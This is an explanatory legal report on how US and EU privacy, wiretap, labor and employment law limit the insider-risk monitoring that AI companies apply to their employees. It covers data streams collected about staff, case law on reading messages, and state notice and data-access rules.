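# Privacy and labor law limits on monitoring employees at AI companies

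## What insider-risk programs collect and which laws apply

An insider-risk program is an organization's system for detecting and handling harm by people with authorized access, such as employees and contractors. AI companies run these programs largely to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The programs record what staff do. Privacy and labor laws govern what a company may record, how it must disclose the recording and what it may do with the results. These laws differ by country and by US state.

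### Why AI companies watch their staff

AI companies fear theft, leaks and sabotage, and two disputes that surfaced at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrate the first two. Federal prosecutors charged a former product engineer with hiding a recorder in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. A filing showed that the engineer had a one-way ticket out of the country (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). OpenAI also alleges that another former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*).

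Both are allegations, and they call for different kinds of evidence. Software on a work laptop can detect files being sent to a personal account. A recorder behind a television may leave no trace in computer logs, so an investigator might have to start with the record of who opened the door. This is one reason security teams want many kinds of data.

### The seven data streams

What the programs collect, or could collect, falls into seven streams.

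| Data stream | What the record holds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs for weights and code | The account, the file, the action and the time | An engineer opening weights that have nothing to do with the engineer's project |
| Alerts on files leaving devices | The file, the device and the destination, such as a USB stick or personal cloud account | Bulk copying shortly before a resignation |
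| Message metadata | Sender, recipient, time and channel, without the text | Contact with a reporter or a competitor |
| Message content | The words of emails, chats and shared documents | A passage that later turns up in a news story |
| Keystrokes and screen images | Whatever a person types or displays, including drafts never sent | Someone retyping secret material into a private account |
| Badge and biometric data | Door entries, fingerprints, face templates | Who was in a restricted room on a given night |
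| Risk scores built from the rest | A number or flag ranking how likely a person is to be a threat | A sudden break from someone's usual pattern of work |

All seven are personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person, if the company can link the record to a user account, a badge or a body. The same test applies to server logs that engineers consider purely technical.

The streams sometimes overlap. The software behind the second stream, which security teams call data loss prevention, often inspects a file's contents to check whether the file is sensitive. That inspection is a form of content monitoring, which means reading or scanning what employees write, say or display on screen. Risk scores differ in that software generates them rather than collecting them. It models what is normal for each account and flags departures from it, which creates a new and possibly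 wrong piece of information about a person.

Logs of prompts to internal AI tools also contain information about employees. Staff at an AI company may spend much of the day typing into a chatbot, and their prompts can include half-formed plans and private worries as well as code. Employers can use this material in lawsuits. In a November 2026 case in New York state court, Dorsia, a members-only hospitality platform, alleges that a former senior engineer used a company-paid account on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan a move to a rival. The engineer allegedly ignored the chatbot's warnings about taking confidential information, according to Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move*. The text of a prompt counts as message content, while the account name and time count as metadata.

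### What is publicly known of practice

The strongest evidence comes from the labs' own job postings. In *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform (Insider Risk)*, Anthropic sought someone to extend the collection of activity data across employees' devices, identity systems and collaboration tools, and to run data loss prevention controls. The data from collaboration tools could be metadata alone or the messages themselves, and the law treats the two very differently. A second Anthropic posting, *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform Infrastructure*, covers the seventh stream, since the job includes building user behavior analytics and anomaly detection with machine learning. A third, *Insider Risk Investigator*, is for someone who triages the alerts, analyzes logs, interviews employees and uses Claude to speed up the work.

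OpenAI has advertised similar jobs. The engineer in its *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* role writes and tunes detection rules, automates investigations from end to end, and supplies evidence to the human resources and legal departments. Supplying that evidence matters legally because security data is then used in decisions about someone's job. Another OpenAI role, *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, listed on Khosla Ventures' job board, involves monitoring social media, news and public records for signs of insider risk. This material is outside the seven streams because it comes from public sources rather than company systems.

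A job posting is good evidence that a company plans to build a monitoring system, but weaker evidence that the system is already in use. It also rarely includes legally relevant details, such as how long the company keeps the data. For information about particular tools, the public has to rely on press reports, the most striking of which cite anonymous sources.

In February 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI's security team uses a customized ChatGPT to look for leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about internal matters appears, the team feeds the text into the tool, which has access to internal documents and to employees' Slack and email messages. The tool finds files or channels that contain the published information, identifies who had access to them, and suggests possible sources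 of the leak. The Information's account rests on one anonymous person familiar with the matter, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. If the account is right, the software has to search the messages of many people who are not under suspicion to identify a few suspects, which matters for most of the relevant law.

The 2025 reports on physical and network controls are similarly sourced. The Financial Times, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, described fingerprint scans for entry to sensitive labs and a system called "tenting", under which only staff admitted to a project may see its code and data or discuss it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) repeats those details and adds that internal systems block internet connections unless someone has approved them. The same unnamed people said the effort sped up after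 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a rival model in January 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Financial Times that the upgrades were part of the company's investment in privacy and security, and the company denied that any single incident had prompted them, according to Design & Reuse. OpenAI has therefore acknowledged tightening security, but the details about fingerprint scans and tenting come from unnamed sources.

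OpenAI also confirmed that it has an insider risk team when it told The Information in 2025 that it had let some of the team's members go. It said it had to adapt to a wider set of threats as it grew, Zafar reported in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. More recently, *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, published by Tom's Guide, credited AI with helping to catch the accused. Meta also has an employee-tracking program.

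### Legal duties that push toward monitoring

Companies do not watch staff only because they want to. Three legal texts push them toward it, with quite different force.

The most direct rule is the US one for cleared contractors, which covers companies that hold or have access to classified information. Under paragraph (d) of eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* (32 CFR, current to July 2026), the contractor must maintain an insider threat program that gathers, integrates and reports "relevant and available information indicative of a potential or actual insider threat." A senior official, normally a US citizen, must run the program, and the contractor must inspect it at least once a year. The contractor must also give federal investigators, on request, security, cybersecurity and human resources records about a person under investigation. eCFR's *§ 117.8 Reporting requirements* also requires contractors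 to report events that indicate an insider threat to classified information.

An AI company falls under this rule if it has access to classified information, and a federal contract alone is not enough. The contractor must apply the rule at its cleared facilities, so the rule gives little support for monitoring a Paris office that handles nothing classified. State law may also exempt this kind of work, as California does for federal defense contracts.

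In the European Union, the relevant text is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission released in final form on July 10, 2025. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act, as the Georgetown research center CSET explains. The Code's safety and security chapter concerns only the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains their statement and the main text. Companies that sign must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders.

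The specific measures are in an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Several bear directly on staff:

- background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that control such access;
- training on how to recognize and report insider threats;
- a registry of every device and location that stores weights, with alerts when anyone copies them to an unmanaged device;
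- a review, at least every six months, of who may reach the weights;
- "periodic personnel integrity testing";
- software that detects suspicious activity on all networks and devices, with a security team to monitor the alerts.

The appendix also calls for email filtering, but only to block phishing from outside. It does not call for searching employees' messages, logging their keystrokes or scoring them as risks. Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they must justify the substitute to the EU's AI Office. This gives some room to a company whose preferred tool is unlawful in a particular country. In the chapter's opening recitals, signatories recognize that other EU laws complement the Code, so signing it does not excuse a company from data protection law. They also recognize that the Code's measure on risk culture does not affect the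 EU directive protecting whistleblowers, so anyone looking for leakers needs to take that directive into account.

California's SB 53 is binding but less specific about method, which it leaves to the company. The bill became law on September 29, 2025, as chapter 138 of that year's statutes (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). It requires a "large frontier developer" to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (California Legislature, *SB53*, digest). The term covers companies that train the most capable models and have, with their affiliates, annual gross revenue above $500 million (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *AI at the Frontier*, 2025). The framework must cover, among other subjects, how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside it (Mayer Brown, 2025).

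These texts support some of the seven streams much more strongly than others. The EU Code clearly supports access logs and alerts on copied weights, and both fit naturally into an SB 53 framework. Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 mentions keystroke logging, screen capture or searches of staff messages. The federal contractor rule does not list them either, but it ties contractors' programs to the government's minimum standards and could require more where classified information is involved. For most employees, a company that wants the more intrusive streams will have to justify them by its own security needs, because it cannot cite a law that requires them.

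### Finding the law that applies

Which laws apply depends mainly on where the employee works, and much less on where the company has its headquarters. German and EU law protect an engineer in Munich who works for a San Francisco lab, and a contract clause choosing California law will not ordinarily remove that protection. In the United States, state, county and city rules apply in addition to federal law. For example, OpenAI's insider-threat job posting cites a San Francisco ordinance, a Los Angeles County ordinance and a California statute on the use of criminal records in hiring, and it adds separate terms for workers in the unincorporated parts of Los Angeles County.

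An employee who works from home in another state or country may be covered by that place's law, regardless of which office the contract names. Searching a chat between someone in Munich and someone in San Francisco affects both people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data that a company processes in the context of its EU office's activities, even if the servers are in California.

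Once the jurisdiction is known, four kinds of law are relevant. OpenAI's reported leak-search tool is a useful test case because it raises issues under all four.

- Interception law covers access to communications, both in transit and in storage. It governs whether the security team may open the Slack and email messages at all.
- Data protection law covers personal data of every kind, from door records to risk scores. It governs how much the tool may search, what staff must know about it beforehand and how long the company may keep the results.
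- Labor law covers employees as a group. It matters if the search turns up people discussing pay or organizing a union, and in some countries elected staff representatives have a say before the company switches the tool on.
- Employment law covers the individual's relationship with the employer, including discipline, discrimination and dismissal. It governs what happens to the person the tool points to.

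Permission under one of the four does not extend to the others. A company may lawfully open a mailbox but still break the law by keeping what it finds for ten years or by firing someone over it.

### One lab, seven offices

Suppose a lab has offices in San Francisco, New York, London, Dublin, Paris, Munich and Zurich, and its security team wants to collect all seven streams at each one. US federal law applies in San Francisco and New York, along with the law of each state. The GDPR applies in Dublin, Paris and Munich, but Ireland, France and Germany each have their own labor and employment laws. The United Kingdom and Switzerland, both outside the EU, have their own data protection statutes.

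The example is realistic. In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) named all seven cities on its site, although the Paris and Munich offices were still only planned. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) reports that the company then had nearly 200 employees in Europe and its regional headquarters in Dublin. Anthropic describes its Zurich office as research-focused, so some of the staff there may well work with sensitive material. OpenAI's own pages show at least five of the seven cities. The company lists jobs in San Francisco, New York, London and Dublin, and OpenAI (2025) announced an office in Munich. The Next Web's *OpenAI deepens European footprint with new hubs in Paris, Brussels* (2024) adds Paris as a sixth.

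The insider-risk engineers, however, seem to be mostly in the United States. Anthropic advertised its insider-risk engineering job in San Francisco, and OpenAI advertised one in San Francisco, New York, Seattle or remotely within the country. OpenAI also recruits security investigators in London, as in *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*, but that team investigates outside adversaries. If the seven-office lab is set up the same way, an alert about an engineer in Munich will go to an analyst in California, who will be handling data that German and EU law still protect.

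## Reading messages and searching devices under United States law

A company's right to read an employee's message depends largely on whether the message is stored or in transit and whose system it is on. A company can usually search stored messages on its own system. Live calls, messages in transit and private accounts have much stronger protection. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the government, not by private employers, so the rules for an AI lab come from statutes, state constitutions and court decisions.

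### What counts as interception

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 extended the Wiretap Act, which restricts intercepting communications, to electronic messages. Another part of the 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, covers access to stored messages. The wiretap offense, in the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), includes attempting to intercept messages and getting someone else to do it, so a lab cannot avoid liability by hiring a vendor. Violators face up to five years in prison, fines of up to $250,000 ($500,000 for an organization) and civil suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy*.

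Intercepting a message means acquiring its contents with a device. This definition excludes metadata, although separate, weaker rules cover tools that record it. Interception does not require a human to read the message. In the Gmail litigation of 2013, a federal judge in San Jose allowed claims over Google's automated scanning of email for advertising to proceed.

Courts have added a requirement about timing, and it decides most workplace cases. The main authority in California is *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines, Inc.* (2002), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Robert Konop, a pilot, ran a password-protected website that criticized the airline's management and the pilots' union. Its terms of use barred managers, but a vice president got in by using the names of two pilots, with their permission. According to Konop's records, the vice president logged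 in more than 20 times under one of those names.

The court held that this was not an interception, because the vice president acquired the pages from storage and not during transmission. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "intercept", which is to stop something before it arrives, and on the structure of the 1986 law, under which police must meet a lower legal standard to obtain stored messages than to tap a line. That difference would make no sense if reading a stored message were also wiretapping. One of the three judges dissented on this point. The majority called the statute "ill-suited to address modern forms of communication", but the other federal appeals courts that had considered the question by 2003 reached the same result.

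Software that copies messages as they arrive can fall under the Wiretap Act. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a tax agency employee who had secretly set a supervisor's email to forward copies of all messages. The copying took place within seconds of each message's arrival, and the court treated it as interception. Data loss prevention software that inspects each outgoing message works at similar speed, so a lab that runs it needs to qualify for one of the Act's exceptions.

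### Consent and the ordinary course of business

Federal law allows an interception if one party to the communication has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or civil wrong. The Eleventh Circuit's *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Company* (1983) concerned the scope of that consent. Carmie Watkins sold Yellow Pages advertising by telephone. The company told its staff that supervisors listened to sales calls for training, but would listen to a personal call only long enough to recognize it as personal. A friend called Watkins during a lunch break and asked about Watkins's job interview with another company. Watkins's supervisor was listening and reported the conversation, and a manager fired Watkins the next day. The company soon reversed the firing, but Watkins left within a week and sued.

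The company argued that Watkins had consented by taking the job knowing about the monitoring policy. The court disagreed, because Watkins had agreed only to the monitoring of sales calls and a brief check on other calls. Knowing that an employer can listen does not amount to consent either.

The company's other defense was the ordinary-course exception, which lets a business listen in on its own telephone extension in the ordinary course of business. The court held that a supervisor may listen to a personal call to determine its nature, but not its contents, and must then hang up. The company's interest in whether Watkins was leaving did not justify listening further, because the ordinary course of business "cannot be expanded to mean anything that interests a ..." The court sent the case back for a trial on how long the supervisor had listened.

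An AI lab would be just as curious about an engineer's interview with a rival, but curiosity is not a defense under *Watkins*. Suspicion that an employee is leaking secrets can be treated differently. In *Briggs v. American Air Filter* (1980), published by Justia, a manager who suspected an employee of passing on confidential information used an extension to listen to and record part of the employee's call with a former colleague. Nobody had warned either of them, but the employer won. Both sides had agreed that it was a business call, however, and the *Watkins* court declined to extend the result to personal calls. The *Briggs* judges also suggested, in a passage quoted in the Texas Workforce Commission's *Monitoring Employees' Telephone Use*, that monitoring suspected personal calls might be justifiable where warnings had failed to control personal use.

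Congress wrote this exception for telephone equipment, and it fits Slack and email poorly. A company that runs its own mail service can also intercept messages when necessary to protect its rights or property. Consent is the safer basis for live scanning because it works for every kind of message.

### Stored messages on company systems

The Stored Communications Act prohibits accessing a communication service's systems without authorization to obtain messages stored there. It exempts access authorized by the service's provider. This exemption is very broad for a company that runs its own email, as the Third Circuit's decision in *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co.* (2003) illustrates.

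Richard Fraser sold insurance exclusively for Nationwide. The company learned that he had drafted letters asking two competitors whether they wanted to acquire policyholders from a group of Nationwide agents, and it worried that he was also revealing secrets. It searched its main file server for Fraser's email, concluded that he was disloyal and ended his contract. The court found no interception, because the messages had already arrived. It also found no violation of the Stored Communications Act, because Nationwide administered the email system and the judges read the Act's exemption literally to cover all searches by the provider. This reasoning did not depend on Fraser's status as an independent contractor, so it applies equally to employees.

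The decision is about as close as case law comes to an ordinary insider-risk search. But many companies no longer run their own servers and instead use outside providers, such as Slack, to host their messages. In *Quon v. Arch Wireless* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a pager company broke the Act by giving a city its police officers' text messages. The city paid for the service, but it was neither the sender nor the recipient of the messages. The US Supreme Court later reversed the Ninth Circuit on a separate constitutional claim and left this holding in place. A California lab using a hosted service should therefore have its employees' written consent to disclosure rather than rely on *Fraser* alone.

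The way a company gains access to messages also matters. Konop lost his interception claim, but the Ninth Circuit revived his claim under the Stored Communications Act. That act lets a "user" of a service authorize someone else to see a message meant for that user. The airline had not shown that either pilot was a user of the site when he lent his name, and being on Konop's list of eligible visitors did not make him one. A security team that borrows a login to read a private staff forum could face the same claim, and spying on employees who are organizing also raises labor-law problems.

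### California's stricter rules

California's Penal Code prohibits intercepting or recording certain communications without the consent of everyone involved. Section 631 covers reading a message in transit, or while someone is sending or receiving it in the state. Section 632 covers using a device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication, such as a private video call. A person whose rights a company violates can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times the actual loss, whichever is greater.

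New York law, like federal law, requires only one party's consent to record a call. But California's stricter rule would still apply to a call recorded in New York with someone in San Francisco. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to calls that brokers in Georgia had recorded with clients in California.

Where the law requires all parties to consent, a signed monitoring policy can supply consent only for the people who signed it. Two engineers who have both signed have arguably consented to having their messages scanned, but a supplier in a shared Slack channel or an engineer's spouse on a call has not signed. The company can notify these outsiders or limit live scanning to internal channels. It can also search messages after delivery, since section 631 refers to messages in transit and the company has a good argument that the section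 does not cover stored ones.

Technical logs carry less risk than recordings. Fisher Phillips' *After Apple* describes a consumer case over data that Apple's apps collected. In September 2024, a federal court initially dismissed the section 632 claim because the plaintiffs had not explained which of the information Apple collected was a "communication". The court also dismissed a claim under a separate wiretap statute because general logging was not the "contents" of a communication. An access log for model weights looks much more like general logging than like a conversation.

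California voters also added a right to privacy to the state constitution in 1972, and it binds private companies. The California Supreme Court set out the test in *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), a challenge by Stanford athletes to drug testing. A plaintiff must show a legally protected privacy interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances and a serious invasion. The defendant can still win by showing that the intrusion serves a legitimate competing interest, though the plaintiff may answer that feasible alternatives would have intruded less. The students lost, partly because athletes already accept physical examinations and they had advance notice of the tests.

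*Hernandez v. Hillsides* (2009) applied these ideas to an office. The director of Hillsides, a home for abused children, learned that someone was viewing pornography at night on a computer in an office that two clerical employees shared. The director hid a camera there without telling them but activated it only after they had gone home, so it never recorded either woman. The California Supreme Court held that the employees could reasonably expect not to have a secret camera in a closed office, even one that belonged to their employer. But they lost because the surveillance was so limited in place, time and purpose that it was not serious or offensive enough for liability.

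A lab that secretly captures every employee's screen all day would struggle to rely on *Hernandez*. Monitoring one machine for a week after a specific alert is much closer to what the court accepted.

### Personal accounts and phones

OpenAI's allegation about the device files shows why security teams want to look at personal accounts. Apple denies the allegation and says its own investigation found no evidence for it (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Accuses Ex-Employee Now At Apple Of Taking Files On Unreleased Device*, 2026). Apple also says it has rules to stop new hires from using a former employer's confidential information (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device*, 2026).

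A search of the laptop itself is easier to justify. In *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002), a California appeals court ordered a former executive to hand over a company-owned computer that the executive had used at home. The executive had signed a policy allowing the employer to monitor its computers, and so had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the personal files on the machine.

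Owning the laptop does not give the company rights over a Gmail account that someone opens on it. Google provides that service, so the exemption that protected Nationwide applies to Google. Courts disagree about how much protection remains once the owner has read a message. *Cert Petition*, which asked the US Supreme Court to review a South Carolina case, describes the conflict. South Carolina's highest court held that webmail is no longer in "electronic storage" once the recipient has opened it, while the Ninth Circuit had held that prior access is irrelevant. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A lab in San Francisco, which is in the Ninth Circuit, should assume that opened mail is protected.

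California Labor Code section 980 bars an employer from requiring or requesting an employee's password for personal social media, or having the employee log in while a manager watches. The statute defines social media broadly enough to include email and text messages. When investigating alleged misconduct, the employer may ask an employee to hand over material it reasonably believes is relevant, but it may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding. By its wording, this exception does not cover the password.

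On personal phones, many companies install a work profile, which keeps work apps and data in a separate compartment that the company controls. The employee's agreement to the profile supports searching that compartment, but it is a poor basis for looking at personal photographs elsewhere on the phone. Federal law gives such personal data weak protection. The Fifth Circuit held in *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012) that the Stored Communications Act does not cover texts and pictures kept on a phone itself. In California, the constitutional privacy right and a state law against taking computer data without permission would provide much of the protection that federal law lacks.

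### Messages to a lawyer

Two courts reached opposite results about employees who wrote to their lawyers from work, and the type of account explains most of the difference.

In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), an executive assistant in California used a company email account to write to a lawyer about suing the company. Company policy limited the computers to business use and warned that the employer might inspect messages. The appeals court held that the emails were not privileged, so the employer could use them in court. It compared them to consulting a lawyer in the employer's conference room, in a loud voice, with the door open. The court ruled this way even though the assistant believed the account's password made the emails private and the company had not been checking email.

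In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), a New Jersey manager wrote to a lawyer through a personal Yahoo account on a company laptop. The browser saved copies of the pages, and the employer's lawyers recovered and read them. New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the messages were still privileged. The company's policy did not clearly address personal webmail, and it allowed occasional personal use. The court added that even a clear warning would not have entitled the company to read an employee's messages with a lawyer in a personal, password-protected account.

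*Stengart* does not bind California courts, but they could reach the same result despite *Holmes*, which concerned a company account. An investigator who comes across such messages should stop reading and let a lawyer outside the investigation decide what to do with them.

### Bhakta v. Apple

A pending California case tests how much an employer can gain by getting staff to mix their work and private devices. Amar Bhakta, who works in digital advertising at Apple, sued the company in December 2024 under a state law that lets employees seek penalties on the state's behalf for Labor Code violations. The suit accuses Apple of spying on its workers (Albergotti, 2024) and barring them from discussing pay and working conditions (Claims Journal, 2024). Apple has said the claims lack merit.

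The complaint in *Bhakta v. Apple, Inc.* (2024) alleges that Apple requires staff to use Apple devices for work but restricts personal use of company-owned iPhones. According to the complaint, most employees therefore use their own phones, which become "Apple-managed" when Apple installs software on them. The complaint quotes a policy under which any data on such a phone is "accessible by Apple in the event of a security search". Bhakta also alleges that Apple allows only one primary iCloud account per device, so a personal account that may hold family photographs and health data becomes tied to work.

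According to the complaint itself, Apple promises in another policy not to look at private data in personal iCloud accounts except as other agreements allow. Bhakta calls that promise deceptive because the other agreements are so broad. The passages on Bhakta's experience describe installed software and a linked account, but not Apple opening a particular photograph or message, so the dispute is mainly about the powers Apple reserves for itself.

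Bhakta's privacy claims rest on an unusual legal theory, which uses Labor Code provisions about employees' lives outside work, forced purchases from the employer and signing unlawful terms. If this theory succeeds, an employee's signature would be part of the violation, not a defense. No court is known to have ruled on the merits. The Daily Journal's *'New-fangled' resolution considered in Apple PAGA lawsuit* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a judge put off deciding whether to send the parties to an early evaluation conference, a procedure meant to resolve such cases quickly. It is unclear what has happened since.

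### An example: from Slack to an open Gmail tab

Suppose a news site publishes details of an unreleased model, and the San Francisco lab's security team searches Slack for phrases from the article. The messages are stored in the lab's own workspace, so the search is not an interception. If staff have consented to disclosure, the search is very probably also lawful under the Stored Communications Act. Limiting it to the relevant phrases and weeks strengthens the lab's position under *Hill*.

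The search points to one engineer, and an analyst inspects that engineer's company laptop. The policy covers the laptop, so looking through its files is also defensible. An open browser tab shows a personal Gmail inbox. Noticing the tab and noting what is already on the screen is probably lawful. *Watkins* concerned telephone calls, but its rule is a sensible guide here, so the analyst should stop once they know the account is personal.

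The lab is most likely to break the law when it clicks on a message. The click fetches mail from Google's servers through the engineer's login, and neither Google nor the engineer has authorized that access. It makes no difference that the engineer forgot to log out or that the message turns out to contain stolen code.

A signed monitoring policy helps with some of these searches much more than others.

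| Search | What a signed policy changes |
|---|---|
| Stored Slack messages | Supplies consent to disclosure and weakens any privacy claim |
| Live scanning of internal channels | Supplies the consent the lab needs, if everyone in the channel has signed |
| Live scanning of channels with outsiders | Satisfies federal law, but not California's all-party rule |
| Files on the company laptop | Largely defeats an expectation of privacy |
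| A personal Gmail account | Very little, since a policy on company devices does not authorize entry to Google's servers |
| Lawyer's messages in a personal account | Nothing, if California courts follow *Stengart* |

The wording of a lab's policy can also limit what it may monitor. The Yellow Pages company in *Watkins* had told staff that it would not listen to personal calls, and the court held it to that limit. Some states, including New York, separately require written notice of electronic monitoring.

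The lab has lawful ways to find out what is in the Gmail account. Its own logs may show that the laptop uploaded a file to Gmail, along with the file's name and the time. The lab can also preserve the laptop as evidence and ask the engineer for the relevant emails under the investigation exception in section 980. If the engineer refuses, the lab can sue and seek the emails from the engineer through the court. The Stored Communications Act bars Google from disclosing the contents of the emails in response to a civil subpoena.

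## Notice, employee data and biometrics under US state law

A signed monitoring policy helps a company defend a search of an employee's messages. Several states also require companies to tell employees before monitoring begins. California gives employees rights over the data that monitoring produces, and Illinois has strict rules for fingerprints and other biometric data.

### Telling employees about monitoring

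New York Civil Rights Law section 52-c took effect on May 7, 2022, according to Justia's *Employers Engaged in Electronic Monitoring; Prior Notice Required* (2021). It applies to private employers that monitor telephone calls, email or internet use. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required*, the employer must give new hires a written notice, have them acknowledge it, and post it where monitored employees can easily see it. The employer must state in the notice that it may monitor any of these communications "at any and all times and by any lawful means."

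An employer can comply with little more than that sentence. It does not have to name its tools, say who reads the results or explain how long it keeps them. The state attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offense, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later offense.

The New York statute has no exception for investigations, but a company that gave proper notice rarely needs one. If an engineer acknowledged the notice on the first day, the statute does not require another before the company monitors that engineer's email more closely. A company that did not give notice violates the statute even if it had good reason to be suspicious.

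Delaware's law, section 705 of the Delaware Code's *Employment Practices* chapter, covers the same kinds of communication. The employer can either show employees an electronic notice each day they use company email or internet access, or give them a single notice that they acknowledge. The penalty is $100 per violation. The law covers the monitoring of Delaware employees, so it does not apply to an engineer in San Francisco just because the employer is incorporated in Delaware, as many technology companies are.

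Both states exempt processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, do not target a particular person, and exist solely to maintain or protect the computer system. A spam filter qualifies. Data loss prevention software may not, because its main purpose is often to protect the company's secrets rather than its computers. An employer using such software would find it much easier to give notice than to argue that the exemption applies.

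Connecticut has regulated electronic monitoring since 1998 and rewrote its law this year. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning the Electronic Surveillance of Employees* (2026), in force since October 1, covers almost any collection of information about employees' activities or communications on the employer's premises, except by direct observation. That includes badge readers and screen capture, which New York's law may not cover. Workplace Privacy Report's *Deadline Imminent for Connecticut's Expanded Electronic Monitoring Law* (2026) notes that employers may also have to give notice of AI note-taking tools and chatbots.

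Connecticut employers must now disclose the specific locations of monitoring as well as its types, and post a notice at those locations. They need not disclose locations where they have reasonable grounds to monitor "for security and employee safety purposes." It is unclear whether security alone is enough, which matters to a company protecting model weights rather than people.

Unlike New York, Connecticut has an exception that lets an employer monitor without prior notice if it has reasonable grounds to believe that employees are breaking the law, violating the legal rights of the employer or other employees, or creating a hostile workplace, and if monitoring may produce evidence of the misconduct. Anyone hired since October 1 must receive a plain-language statement about this exception before starting work. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

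Maine's new law on employer surveillance took effect on July 29, 2026. Employers must tell job candidates about surveillance during the interview process and give current employees written notice every year, according to the Maine Department of Labor. Employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in an employee's home or personal vehicle unless the job requires it, and employees may refuse to install data-collection apps on their own phones (Littler's *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring*). Fines range from $100 to $500 per violation (Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*).

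New York's law matters most for the seven-office lab because the lab has an office there. The other three matter mainly for remote staff. A lab that wants engineers in Maine to put a work profile on their personal phones needs to offer company phones to those who refuse. But Connecticut's law probably does not cover someone working from home, since it concerns information collected on the employer's premises.

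These penalties are all too small to matter to a large AI company. The larger risk is that a company that fails to give notice will have a weaker defense under the wiretap laws if it argues that staff consented to monitoring.

### What California employees can demand

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has applied fully to employees, contractors and job applicants since January 1, 2023, when an exemption for most employment data expired. The Act defines a "consumer" as any California resident, so an employer has to treat a resident's work data much as it treats customer data. It applies to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, including annual revenue of roughly $27 million, which any large AI lab exceeds.

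The detailed rules are in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026). A company must give employees a notice at or before the point of collection. The notice must state the categories of data, the purposes, how long the company will keep each category (or how it will decide), and whether it sells or shares the data. New York's one-sentence warning would not come close to meeting these requirements. A company that does not give the notice may not collect the data.

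Even with notice, a company may collect, use and keep only the data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Under the regulations, this depends on the minimum data needed, the possible harm to people and the safeguards in place. The purpose must also match what people would reasonably expect. In one example, a person who gives a fingerprint to unlock a device would expect the business to use it only for that. By the same reasoning, a lab that takes fingerprints for a server-room door should not start using them to check when people arrive at work.

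If a purpose fails this test, the company needs the employee's consent. Accepting broad terms that mix data processing with unrelated matters does not count as consent. A general clause in an employment contract may therefore not provide the required consent, even if it helps a lab under the wiretap laws.

Employees can also ask for a copy of their data, including inferences the company has drawn about them. The state attorney general concluded in 2022 that this right covers inferences a business generates internally. An employee could therefore ask for a risk score, although the company would not have to reveal a trade secret, such as the formula behind the score. The company normally has 45 days to respond and can take another 45 if it needs them.

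A suspect can use the right to a copy to try to find out what the security team knows. The Act does not restrict a company's ability to exercise or defend legal claims, and the company can withhold privileged material. It can also refuse a search that would take disproportionate effort, for example where records are hard to search and it keeps them only for legal or compliance reasons. Security logs will rarely fit that description, because security teams build them to be searchable. The company must also withhold some data to protect the employee, including passwords and fingerprint templates.

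The right to deletion is weaker for an employee under suspicion. A company may refuse to delete data it reasonably needs for security, so an engineer cannot make it erase access logs. A company also violates the law if it retaliates against an employee for making any of these requests.

### The security exceptions

The regulations give extra protection to "sensitive personal information," which includes biometric data used to identify someone, account logins combined with passwords, union membership, and the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages unless the business is the intended recipient. It is unclear whether an employer is the intended recipient of a message between two of its engineers, so a cautious lab would assume that it is not.

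Employees can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, but the company can ignore that instruction for certain security purposes. One exception covers security incidents that compromise personal information. An example in the regulations is an employer that scans outgoing emails to stop staff from leaking sensitive personal information. This exception doesn't cover scanning the same emails for other purposes.

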